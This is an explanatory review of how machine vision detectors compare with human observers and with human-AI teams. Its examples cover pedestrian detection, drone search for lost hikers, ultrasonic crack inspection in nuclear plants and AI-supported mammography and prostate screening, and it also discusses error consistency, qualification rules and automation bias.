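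The classifiers were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures. On distorted ones, people's errors coincided more with other people's than with almost any classifier's, and no classifier agreed with people nearly as much overall as people agreed with each other.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to which networks made human-like errors. Vision transformers were often the most accurate on clear pictures, but their errors were the least human-like under moderate distortion. Under severe distortion, convolutional networks made less human-like errors than transformers did, and their error consistency with people fell to nearly zero for heavy blur and noise. Models trained on both pictures and text made human-like errors most consistently. Xu and colleagues could not tell how much of these differences came from training rather than design.

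This was again a test of classifiers, with only four people for each level of distortion, so it did not measure error consistency between drivers and rail detectors. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a detector that misses objects as often as people do will have trouble with the same images. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a machine more predictable and its failures easier to accept. But a detector that makes different errors may be more useful to a person checking the same images.

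A detector can also miss different objects in similar images. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows two nearly identical pictures of four people. The detector finds three people in each picture, but not the same three, so its score is 75% both times. The article argues that inconsistent errors are harder to trace to a cause, and reports that adjustments such as image compression and brightening raised consistency by up to 5%.

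However, a more consistent detector is not always safer. Missing a person on the track in one frame and finding them in the next delays the warning by only a fraction of a second, but a detector that consistently misses the same person may not report them before the train arrives. Developers may still find the consistent error easier to diagnose.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Researchers can find errors that repeat across thousands of images by comparing miss rates for different groups of people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared the miss rates of eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall, photographed from a vehicle in 31 European cities. A program used the labelled positions of each pedestrian's joints to work out whether the legs were together, whether an elbow was bent and which joints were hidden.

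At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The differences between groups were:

| Missed more often | Missed less often | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90 degrees or more | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
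| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 points |

*Averages over eight detectors, from Khoshkdahan and colleagues.*

In the first row, the detectors missed about 27% of people with their legs together and 20% of the others. People often stand with their legs together, for example while waiting at a crossing. Someone seen from the side may be walking across the car's path, and a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by a parked car may be about to step out. The people detectors miss most often may therefore also be in the most danger.

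The differences depend strongly on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed people with their legs together 15.7 percentage points more often than others. At a threshold of zero, where every box counts, the gap was 4.6 points. The overall miss rate fell from 51.3% to 5.5%, so the network had often marked the people it missed at 0.75, but with low confidence. A threshold of zero would produce far too many false alarms for a car.

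These failures also depend on the detector. At the 0.25 threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.6% of pedestrians. Hiding the right knee raised its miss rate by 6.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.7 for all eight detectors. Its developers trained it on several large datasets before specialising it for pedestrians, which may have helped. However, its design also differs from the others.

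Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the larger pedestrians, and the differences remained, so small pedestrian size does not explain them. But some poses can coincide with occlusion. A person seen from the side hides some of their own joints, and people who stand still may gather in groups and hide one another. The researchers analysed pose and occlusion separately, so some of the difference by viewing direction could be an effect of hidden joints.

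The study also didn't test people on the same photographs. Human observers presumably find a half-hidden pedestrian harder to notice too, but it is unclear whether they have the same difficulty with pedestrians whose arms are straight or who are seen from the side. If they don't, the detector adds a danger that human observers don't already pose.

The evidence on children also lacks a direct comparison between detectors and drivers. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they missed adults. In the Russian field experiments, drivers also noticed child-sized targets much later than adult-sized ones. Testers would have to measure both on child-sized figures at the same distances to learn whether detectors do as well as drivers or much worse.

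Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study in which detectors' precision in low light was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin. They also cite a more recent study that found larger differences between groups of pedestrians at night, using datasets with fewer than 5,000 labelled pedestrians each. These figures compare groups of pedestrians, so they don't measure how far a detector's overall performance falls at night, or whether it falls more than a driver's.

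Results for bad weather can also be misleading when the images being compared show different scenes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran the detector YOLOv8 on ordinary COCO photographs and on a collection of images showing rain, snow and fog. It found 64.3% of the people in the ordinary photographs and 66.1% in the bad-weather ones. The weather is unlikely to have improved detection, and the people in those images may simply have been larger or less crowded. To measure the effect of weather, testers have to film the same scene, with people at the same distances, in fog and in clear air.

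The other collections were much harder for the detector. It found 31.5% of the people in pictures of handmade objects, 29.7% in paintings, 24.9% in sketches, 13.2% in cartoons and 9.5% in tattoos. Most people would recognise a cartoon figure at once, so these images are probably difficult only for the detector. The results matter little for detecting people on railway tracks, but they show how much a detector's performance can depend on the style of its training images.

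### Lost hikers and suspicious bags

*Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) directly compares people and a detector searching the same images. The comparison was made for the Croatian mountain rescue service, whose drones photograph the ground during searches for missing people. A day's search produces more than 2,000 photographs, and an observer needs 5 to 45 seconds for each, or 3 to 25 hours in total. The paper's detector takes less than a second per photograph.

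The researchers staged searches in the kind of rocky, bushy terrain where the service works. The people playing the missing hikers carried GPS locators, so the reference standard did not depend on anyone spotting them in the photographs. The researchers chose typical clothes, poses and hiding places, and flew the drones at different times of day and in different weather.

The algorithm found a larger share of the missing people than the experts did. Gotovac and colleagues give some likely reasons why observers miss people. Lost people look small in the photographs and often wear green, brown or white clothes that blend into the ground. The many shadows and objects in the landscape can distract observers, who also become less attentive as they work through hundreds of photographs.

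The algorithms make many errors of the opposite kind. In an earlier test, the same group ran three methods on 500 photographs:

| Method | People found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Older method without a neural network | 75 | 325 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85 | 61 |
| Search for conspicuous areas, then a neural network | 89 | 167 |

*Counts derived from the recall and precision that Gotovac and colleagues report.*

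The most sensitive method found four more people than Faster R-CNN but raised 106 more false alarms. In a search for a missing person, the four extra detections could easily be worth the false alarms, as long as someone can check everything the method marks.

A real search would produce far more false alarms for each person found. Every photograph in this test contained at least one person, so Faster R-CNN raised at least 0.6 false alarms per photograph and the most sensitive method at least 1.7. If they raise false alarms just as often in photographs without people, then on a day with 2,000 photographs and one missing hiker, Faster R-CNN would raise more than 1,200 and the most sensitive method more than 3,300.

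The staged searches also took place in the type of landscape the researchers had developed the algorithm for. Gotovac and colleagues expect that an experienced observer would probably do better than the algorithm in surroundings it was not adequately trained for. Their result is good evidence that, in Croatian karst, an algorithm can find more people than experts do. A rescue service working in snow or dense forest would need to repeat the comparison there.

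Most published studies of baggage screening compare detectors with one another rather than with people. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compares several detectors and notes that human operators still do most of the inspection. Most scanners produce a flat image from a single angle, so the contents of a bag overlap and can hide a weapon from both the operator and the detector. Laptops left in bags make it harder for people to find threats, and detectors have particular trouble with small items such as bullets.

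A fair test of baggage screening would be easier to set up than most, because testers can pack the bags themselves and know what is inside. They would also have to keep weapons about as rare as they are at real checkpoints, since people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Without such a test, a detector's high score on a public collection of X-rays does not show whether it misses the same weapons as screeners do.

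### Can a program tell when a detector has missed someone?

If a detector's misses can't all be prevented, a second program could warn when one is likely. Zimmermann and colleagues built such a monitor for YOLOv8. It rejects images in which the detector has probably missed a person and accepts the rest.

The monitor combines the detector's feature maps with the output of DINO, a large network that has learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures. It turns the two descriptions of an image into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and calculates their similarity:

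s = (e₁ · e₂)/(|e₁| |e₂|)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In training, the researchers labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it, and adjusted the monitor until safe images had high similarity and unsafe ones low similarity. They then set the cut-off so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe images.

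In 2,693 COCO photographs containing people, YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of the people overall and 15.5% of those in the accepted images.

Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images barely helped, reaching 65.1% to 65.5%. This makes sense because the photographs came from the same collection as the detector's training images. The detector misses many people in ordinary pictures, so a program that only flags unusual ones will overlook most of its failures. The comparison favours the new monitor, since only it was trained on examples of the detector's misses. But a simpler program trained on the same examples, using DINO's output alone, reached only 69.1%.

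The monitor doesn't find any of the missed people. It raises the score by removing difficult images from the count, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images it rejects. Their figures do allow a lower bound on how many people were in them. If a is the share of people who appear in accepted images and r is the detector's sensitivity in the rejected ones, then:

0.845a + r(1 − a) = 0.643

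At least 24% of the people were in images that the monitor rejected. This minimum assumes that the detector found nobody in those images. If it found half the people in them, the share would be 59%.

The monitor may reject fewer images on a railway. The COCO photographs contain four people on average, and missing one person is enough to make an image unsafe, so crowded scenes are likely to be rejected. A camera on a train mostly records empty track. The 5% rate of wrong rejections comes from photographs with people in them and may not hold on empty track. If it did, and the monitor judged ten images a second separately, it would raise a false warning every two seconds on average. A train could not brake for each one, so developers would have to combine warnings over time without delaying the real ones too much.

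The monitor also helps less when the images are unfamiliar. In bad weather, sensitivity on accepted images was 71.4%, up from 66.1% without the monitor. Averaged over all six unusual collections, it was 34.2%, up from 29.1%, so an operator who relied on the monitor would accept images in which the detector had missed about two thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for new kinds of images as well as ordinary ones, but these results contradict that.

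Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable extra computing time, which Zimmermann and colleagues have yet to measure. Lowering the detector's own threshold, which was 0.5 in this experiment, also reduces misses and takes less computing. In the pedestrian study, lowering YOLOv12-X's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 cut its miss rate from 27.5% to 18.9% but caused more false alarms. To choose between the two methods, an operator would need to compare how many people each misses when both cause the same number of unnecessary stops.

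## Did a crack detector outperform ultrasonic inspectors?

Inspectors at nuclear power plants use ultrasound to look for cracks inside steel pipes and reactor parts. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with three experienced inspectors on 200 ultrasonic images of a pipe weld, 86 of which contained cracks. The network identified all 86 with no false alarms, a performance the paper calls "superhuman". Six years later, a system from the lead author's company was screening inspection data at a Swedish nuclear plant. But the 2019 test doesn't show that such a system finds more cracks than inspectors do in a real plant, and the later tests described here did not compare the two directly.

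### How echoes become an image

An ultrasonic probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. The shear waves in this study travel through steel at about 3,200 metres per second. If an echo returns after 20 microseconds, the sound has travelled 64 mm there and back, so the reflector is 32 mm away. With a beam tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, the reflector is about 23 mm below the surface.

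An A-scan is a graph of echo strength over time at one probe position. Software places A-scans from successive positions side by side to make an image called a B-scan. Each image in the study combined 454 A-scans. The inspectors saw the full data, while the network received a cropped version reduced to 256 by 256 points.

The study used austenitic stainless-steel welds, whose internal structure makes ultrasonic images noisy. A program that reports every echo above a certain strength works poorly on such welds, so inspectors learn to recognise the pattern of a crack in the noise.

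### Making 20,000 images from three cracks

A network needs thousands of examples to learn such patterns, but cracked parts from power plants are scarce and may be radioactive, and realistic copies are expensive to make. Virkkunen and colleagues had one pipe with three real cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The Finnish company Trueflaw had made the cracks by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal, which causes thermal fatigue.

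The researchers used these three cracks to make many "virtual flaws". The software compares the scan of a crack with a scan of flawless metal, point by point, and keeps the difference. It can then weaken this difference and add it to another part of the scan. In simplified form:

new signal = local background + k × (crack scan − flawless scan)

Suppose a point reads 70 over the crack and 20 over flawless metal, so the crack contributes 50. With k = 0.5, the software adds 25 to a point elsewhere that reads 15, giving 40. The weaker echo represents a smaller crack. This assumes that an echo's strength matters most for detection, but the echo of a real small crack may also have a different shape.

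Virkkunen and colleagues made 20,000 images this way to train the network and monitor its progress. In some of them, the software copied a patch of flawless metal instead of a crack. Without these images, the network could have done just as well in training by learning to spot traces of the copying instead of cracks.

### What the perfect score shows

The 200 test images were new to the network, but they showed the same three physical cracks as the training images. A network that had memorised the echoes of those cracks could get a perfect score and still miss a different one.

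If the 86 cracks had been independent, finding them all would support a sensitivity of at least 96.6% with 95% confidence. But there were only three different cracks, and finding all three supports a lower bound of only 37%. The images placed the cracks against different backgrounds, so the test is reasonable evidence that the network can find these three cracks in varying noise, but it provides very little evidence about other cracks.

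Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three flaws are "clearly insufficient" to capture natural variation, and they don't expect the network to work for more general crack detection without changes. In the 2021 journal version, they claimed only human-level performance. They also warned that the network might have learned the repeated background, the three crack patterns or traces of the editing, and that proper validation would need completely separate data.

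The inspectors could also learn to recognise the three cracks, because they practised on similar images. But most did only a few practice runs of 150 images, far fewer images than the network had. Their years of experience with other cracks also helped less than they would in a plant, where every crack is different.

The network also had an easier task, because it only had to decide whether an image contained a crack, which makes it a classifier rather than a detector. Inspectors in an earlier study with the same kind of images had to mark where each crack was, and the 2019 test used a modified version of that study's software. An inspector who marks the wrong spot in a cracked image misses the crack and raises a false alarm, but a network that reacts to the wrong spot still scores a hit.

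This also makes the false alarms hard to compare. The network could raise at most 114, one for each image without a crack, whereas an inspector who marks locations can raise several in a single image. The three inspectors differed widely in how many they raised. Virkkunen and colleagues suspect that one inspector raised so many that the results no longer showed the expected link between crack size and detection.

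### Where the 0.9 mm figure comes from

The paper summarises each result as a90/95, the crack size at which testers can be 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 90%. The three inspectors' values were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm, and the network's was 0.9 mm. But the network's figure is the size of the smallest crack it found.

The usual method of fitting a probability-of-detection curve doesn't work without misses, because the fit keeps improving as the curve gets closer to 100% at every tested size, so no curve is best. Virkkunen and colleagues therefore added 30 misses of zero-size cracks to every set of results. Nobody can find a crack of size zero, so these misses add no information about real cracks. They also slightly improved the inspectors' values, so they don't explain the network's lead.

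Unlike the network's value, the inspectors' values include a margin for statistical uncertainty. Supporting the 0.9 mm figure in the traditional way would require finding 29 out of 29 cracks of about that size. The smallest physical crack was 1.6 mm deep, so any smaller crack in the test was simulated by weakening the echo of a larger one.

The comparison also depends on which inspectors are chosen. In the earlier study, nine people attending an advanced inspection course each examined 150 images, and the researchers excluded one for raising too many false alarms. Most of the others achieved an a90/95 between 1 and 2.5 mm, and the best reached 1 mm with fewer than 20 false alarms. The network's a90/95 was only 0.1 mm smaller than that person's, although the two were tested on different images.

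Other features of the test probably helped the inspectors perform better than they would at work. The researchers used only the beam angle at which the cracks were most visible. Cracks were also present in 43% of the images, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A network might therefore have a larger advantage in a plant than in this test, but only if it can recognise cracks that were not in its training data.

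### Can a network recognise cracks in other welds?

Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection*, trained a network on several kinds of artificial flaw, including cracks that form as a weld solidifies, notches cut with electric sparks and simple simulated flaws. The network performed well on flaws larger than those in its training data, but how well it generalized depended on the kind of flaw it was trained on.

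Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested Box, a commercial system from Trueflaw, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*. They work at two US government laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge, and did not develop Box. They scanned mock-ups of dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, and a few were notches.

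A highly qualified inspector who knew the flaw locations checked everything that Box reported. If Box reported the same flaw several times, the inspector counted one hit and ignored the duplicates. The April 2025 version of Box found 37 of the 40 flaws (92.5%). Its precision was 0.44, which corresponds to about 47 false alarms.

A few months later, a newer version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. Lowering the old version's threshold could have had the same effect, so this result alone doesn't show that the new version is better at telling cracks from noise. Finding 40 out of 40 flaws would support a sensitivity of at least 92.8% if the flaws were independent. Elen still lists the high false-alarm rate as a limitation in a later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*.

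No inspector searched the same scans without knowing the answers, so the test can't show whether Box does better or worse than people. Box, a later commercial product, had trouble with false alarms on physical mock-ups, while the 2019 network had none on its edited images. The welds and the task were different, so comparing these results doesn't show how much performance fell.

Elen and colleagues also report on a research network trained on images of specimen A, a steel plate with four saw cuts about 10 centimetres long. They tested it on two pipe sections:

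| Test specimen | Flaws in it | Flaw images found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 thermal fatigue cracks | 0 of 128 | 0 of 352 |
| D | 3 thermal fatigue cracks, 4 saw cuts | 262 of 270 | 0 of 327 |

*Results from Elen and colleagues.*

On specimen C, the network labelled every image as flawless, but its accuracy was 73% because 73% of the images were flawless. The type of flaw alone can't explain the failure, since specimen D also had thermal fatigue cracks and the network found nearly all the flaw images from that specimen. A different model that looks for anomalies found 268 of 269 flaw images from specimen D but also flagged 183 of the 327 flawless ones.

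Preparing the data better may help. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, trained several kinds of model on about 500 samples from one weld specimen and tested them on three others. They report good performance on the new specimens after choosing suitable signal features. So a network trained on one weld can sometimes find flaws in another, but a developer who tests only on the original weld won't know when it fails on others.

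### From field trials to Ringhals

Trueflaw worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research organisation, to develop a system for examining another part of the reactor, the 60 to 80 openings in the vessel's thick steel lid. The ultrasonic data for one lid would stretch for more than 6 kilometres, and only about 6 millimetres of it may deserve a closer look. Analysts work through the data in shifts, day and night, while the reactor is shut down.

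The system flags suspicious regions in the data, and a qualified analyst decides what they show. In a 2022 technical brief, EPRI describes a US plant where analysts had missed or misjudged cracks in several inspections in a row. When the developers ran the software on the old data, it flagged 13% of the data, including all the regions with cracks.

This is the strongest evidence here that software can draw attention to cracks that people overlook. However, the plant was an interesting test case because people had failed there, so it can't show how often the software misses cracks that people find. Flagging a crack also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since analysts had seen some of these cracks and misjudged them, and could do so again.

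EPRI then tried the software during a scheduled inspection at another US plant. It first flagged about 5% of the data from the plant's previous inspection, partly because of a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on three of those old files, which reduced the share to 2%. In the new inspection of 78 openings, the model again flagged about 2%, or 141 metres of the 7 kilometres of data.

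The EPRI team reached the same findings as the company that carried out the official inspection. That company's analysis was the reference standard, so a crack that both overlooked would not have counted as a miss. The clearer benefit is the time saved, as EPRI (2025) reports that the software cut the review from four days to about four hours in one field trial. This saving does not show that the software finds more cracks than people do.

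In June 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use such software in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). The Swedish Qualification Centre had approved the system after tests on metal mock-ups with known flaws. The press release names Iikka Virkkunen, the lead author of the 2019 study, as Trueflaw's chief executive.

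EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the qualification. In the open part, inspectors could study the mock-ups beforehand. In the blind part, nobody told them where the flaws were. The software had to flag every flaw before any analyst could start. The analysts then examined the flagged areas, with access to the rest of the data, and all who took the test passed. The developers had frozen the model, so it always gives the same output for the same data.

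During the first inspection at Ringhals, the analysts initially reviewed all the data themselves because they did not trust the software. According to EPRI Journal, they became confident within several days that the software wasn't missing anything. In the second inspection, at another of the plant's reactors, they relied on it from the start.

This is weak evidence about how often the software misses cracks. Cracks are rare, and if the first reactor lid had none, there was nothing for the software to miss. People who check thousands of flawless scans can also overlook a crack that the software has missed. The article gives neither the number of flaws in the blind test nor the number of analysts who would have passed without the software.

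EPRI helped develop the system and has an interest in its success, so an independent account with these figures would be valuable. But EPRI's claim is more modest than the one from 2019. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, an EPRI technical leader, told EPRI Journal that people are "much better than AI" at the difficult part of the work, and that the software takes over the monotonous part.

### What European qualification requires

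In 2021, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published guidance on such systems, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning*, which covers four uses. The software can check an analysis that a person has finished, alert a person who still reviews all the data, select the data for a person to review, or work alone. ENIQ concludes that the software needs qualification in all four cases, including the first, where its results could still influence the analyst.

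Ringhals relied on the software to select data. In such cases, ENIQ wants the qualification to focus on whether the software finds and locates flaws, because inspectors depend on it to rule out flaws in the areas it doesn't flag.

The developer must make a written case that the system can do its job, called a technical justification, and the system must then pass practical trials. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the current edition of the general rules, explains that testing enough flaws of every kind to demonstrate performance statistically would often be impractical. The developer therefore also uses physics, computer models and experience to argue that the trial results apply to flaws outside the trial.

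This argument is harder to make for a neural network. If an inspector looks for echoes above a certain strength, physics can show which cracks would produce them. Nobody can derive which cracks a network will recognise in the same way, and ENIQ expects the justification for a network to depend more on experiments. Those experiments need many varied flaws, which inspection researchers lack.

ENIQ's main recommendations for machine learning are:

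- The developer freezes the software before qualification. A retrained version, like the one EPRI made during its field trial, would need a new assessment.
- The training data include representative flaws and flawless areas, and the developer discloses any virtual or simulated flaws.
- The final trial uses data that played no part in development. It should be a single blind trial, while conventional methods usually have an open trial as well.
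- The trial includes difficult flaws, which for a network may mean types that were rare in its training data. It may also include flaws smaller than the required size, to show how much margin the system has.

The 2019 images would make a poor final trial by these standards, because the same three cracks appeared in training. To pass the trial, a system may have to find every flaw above a set size. The pass mark doesn't depend on how inspectors perform, so a system can qualify without anyone measuring whether it finds more cracks than they do.

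ENIQ also recommends monitoring the false-alarm rate in service as an early warning. An inspection produces far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses, so ENIQ expects extra false alarms to usually be the first sign that a network is processing unfamiliar data. EPRI's results from the plant with the overlooked cracks fit this pattern. Most of the data there came from an inspection setup that was rare in the training data. The software flagged 13% of the data, compared with 2% in the field trial, but still detected every crack.

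On specimen C, the research network missed all 128 flaw images and raised no false alarms in 352 flawless ones. An operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would have had no warning. To catch such a failure, operators would also have to run the software regularly on known flaws recorded with the same equipment and on the same kind of weld.

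## What happens when a person and a detector examine the same images together?

A detector often works with a person, and their combined performance then matters more than that of either alone. The detector can filter what the person examines, as at the Ringhals nuclear plant. It can mark suspicious places while the person looks at the whole image. It can also act as a second reader that examines every image independently, with a rule for settling disagreements.

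### When a pair beats either member

Suppose an observer and a detector each find 80 of 100 lost hikers in drone photographs. If the detector is a second reader and a report from either one counts, the pair misses only the hikers that both miss. Using the detector as a filter means the pair finds only the hikers that both would find. How well each arrangement works depends on how much their misses overlap, which error consistency measures.

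| Error consistency | Missed by both | Pair finds, second reader | Pair finds, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent misses) | 4 | 96 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 | 72 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20 | 80 | 80 |

*Invented example.*

A detector used as a second reader helps most when it and the observer miss different hikers. A detector used as a filter does the most harm in that case, so it needs a much lower threshold. If the detector finds 99 of the 100 hikers, the filtered pair finds at least 79, and the observer may still have far fewer photographs to examine. A second reader adds its own false alarms to the observer's, while a filter removes any that the observer would have raised on a discarded photograph.

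Filtering also makes targets more common in the remaining images, which could help because people miss more targets when they are rare. The benefit may be small in breast screening. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe points out that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the examinations raises the prevalence to only 0.8%. By contrast, a filter that kept every crack but only 2% of the data would make cracks 50 times as common.

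When the detector marks images for the observer, the result depends on how she responds to the marks. Suppose the detector marks 80 of the 100 hikers, and the observer finds 95% of those. If she searches the rest of each photograph as carefully as before, she also finds 16 of the 20 unmarked hikers, for a total of 92. If she relies on the marks and finds only 8 of the 20, the total drops to 84. If she also dismisses too many correct marks and finds only 85% of the marked hikers, the total drops to 76, which is fewer than either she or the detector finds alone.

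### The MASAI breast screening trial

The strongest evidence on people and detectors examining images together comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

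In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the AI also marked suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the rate without it.

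| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Rates from Gommers and colleagues and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*; the cancer counts follow from the published rates.*

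The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.2, so the AI-supported workflow passed. The difference is about 11 women, and the interval ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, though both ecancer and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describe the result as a 12% reduction in these cancers.

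The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). It comes mostly from the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening. Since the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Some of those undiagnosed cancers would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

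According to Sánchez, the AI-supported workflow reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. Having one radiologist read each examination would have halved the workload, so roughly one examination in ten still had a second reader. For a screening programme short of radiologists, this saving may be as valuable as the extra cancers found.

MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with the AI for most women, but it does not show that the AI could read mammograms alone. The AI did not read any group's mammograms without a radiologist, so the 80.5% sensitivity is for the AI and the radiologists together. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its scores. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the results may not carry over to other settings, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography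 machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues tested an AI as an independent second reader of mammograms in Stockholm. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the AI performed on par with two radiologists, both when paired with one radiologist and when used alone. The Stockholm study therefore provides some support for the view that an AI could read mammograms alone, but MASAI does not.

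### Prostate scans with AI assistance

The MASAI results do not show how a particular radiologist would have judged the same images without help. Twilt, Saha and colleagues tested this in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), using the AI from PI-CAI, which had already outperformed radiologists on its own. Their 61 readers included 34 experts, who had each read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year.

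Each reader examined 60 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and risk score and once without. For half of each reader's scans, the reading with AI came first. The full set had 360 scans, 122 of them from men with significant cancer.

| Measure | All readers, without AI | All readers, with AI | Gain for experts | Gain for non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
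| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |

*Results from Twilt and colleagues.*

Non-experts gained more than experts on every measure. With AI, they had a higher AUC than experts without it, but they still raised more false alarms.

The modest averages hide many changes of mind. In 608 of 3,660 pairs of readings, about one in six, the reader switched between calling a scan suspicious and calling it clear. From the cancer rates that Twilt and colleagues give for each kind of change, we can work out how many of these switches were right:

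| Change with AI | Scans with cancer | Scans without significant cancer |
|---|---|---|
| From clear to suspicious | about 54 (better) | about 224 (worse) |
| From suspicious to clear | about 21 (worse) | about 309 (better) |

Readers therefore corrected about 54 misses but made about 21 new ones. The AI may not have caused all of these changes. People can judge the same scan differently on two occasions, and nobody in the study read the scans twice without AI.

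The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947, so readers using the AI did better than readers working alone but no better than the AI alone. Readers often kept their incorrect findings even when the AI's output contradicted them. Twilt and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped, since the readers had practised on only six scans. But the AI had already done well on patients from the same hospitals. At a hospital where it performed worse, following it more closely could do more harm.

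### When people trust the detector too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram was. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

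| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Results of Dratsch and colleagues, as reported by Sánchez.*

These very large differences probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms unaided. The problem isn't specific to machines either. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

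*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

The readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their specificity on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%, whereas blind trust in the marks would have lowered it. Readers may have demanded more evidence before reporting a cancer in the AI round, which would produce both changes. That round always came second, so the experiment can't show whether the AI or the repetition made them stricter.

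The overall effect also depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses 10%, a 32-point drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers lowers total sensitivity by 3.2 points, and readers can offset this by finding 3.6 percentage points more of the cancers it marks. If it misses 35%, as in this test, they would need to find 17 points more.

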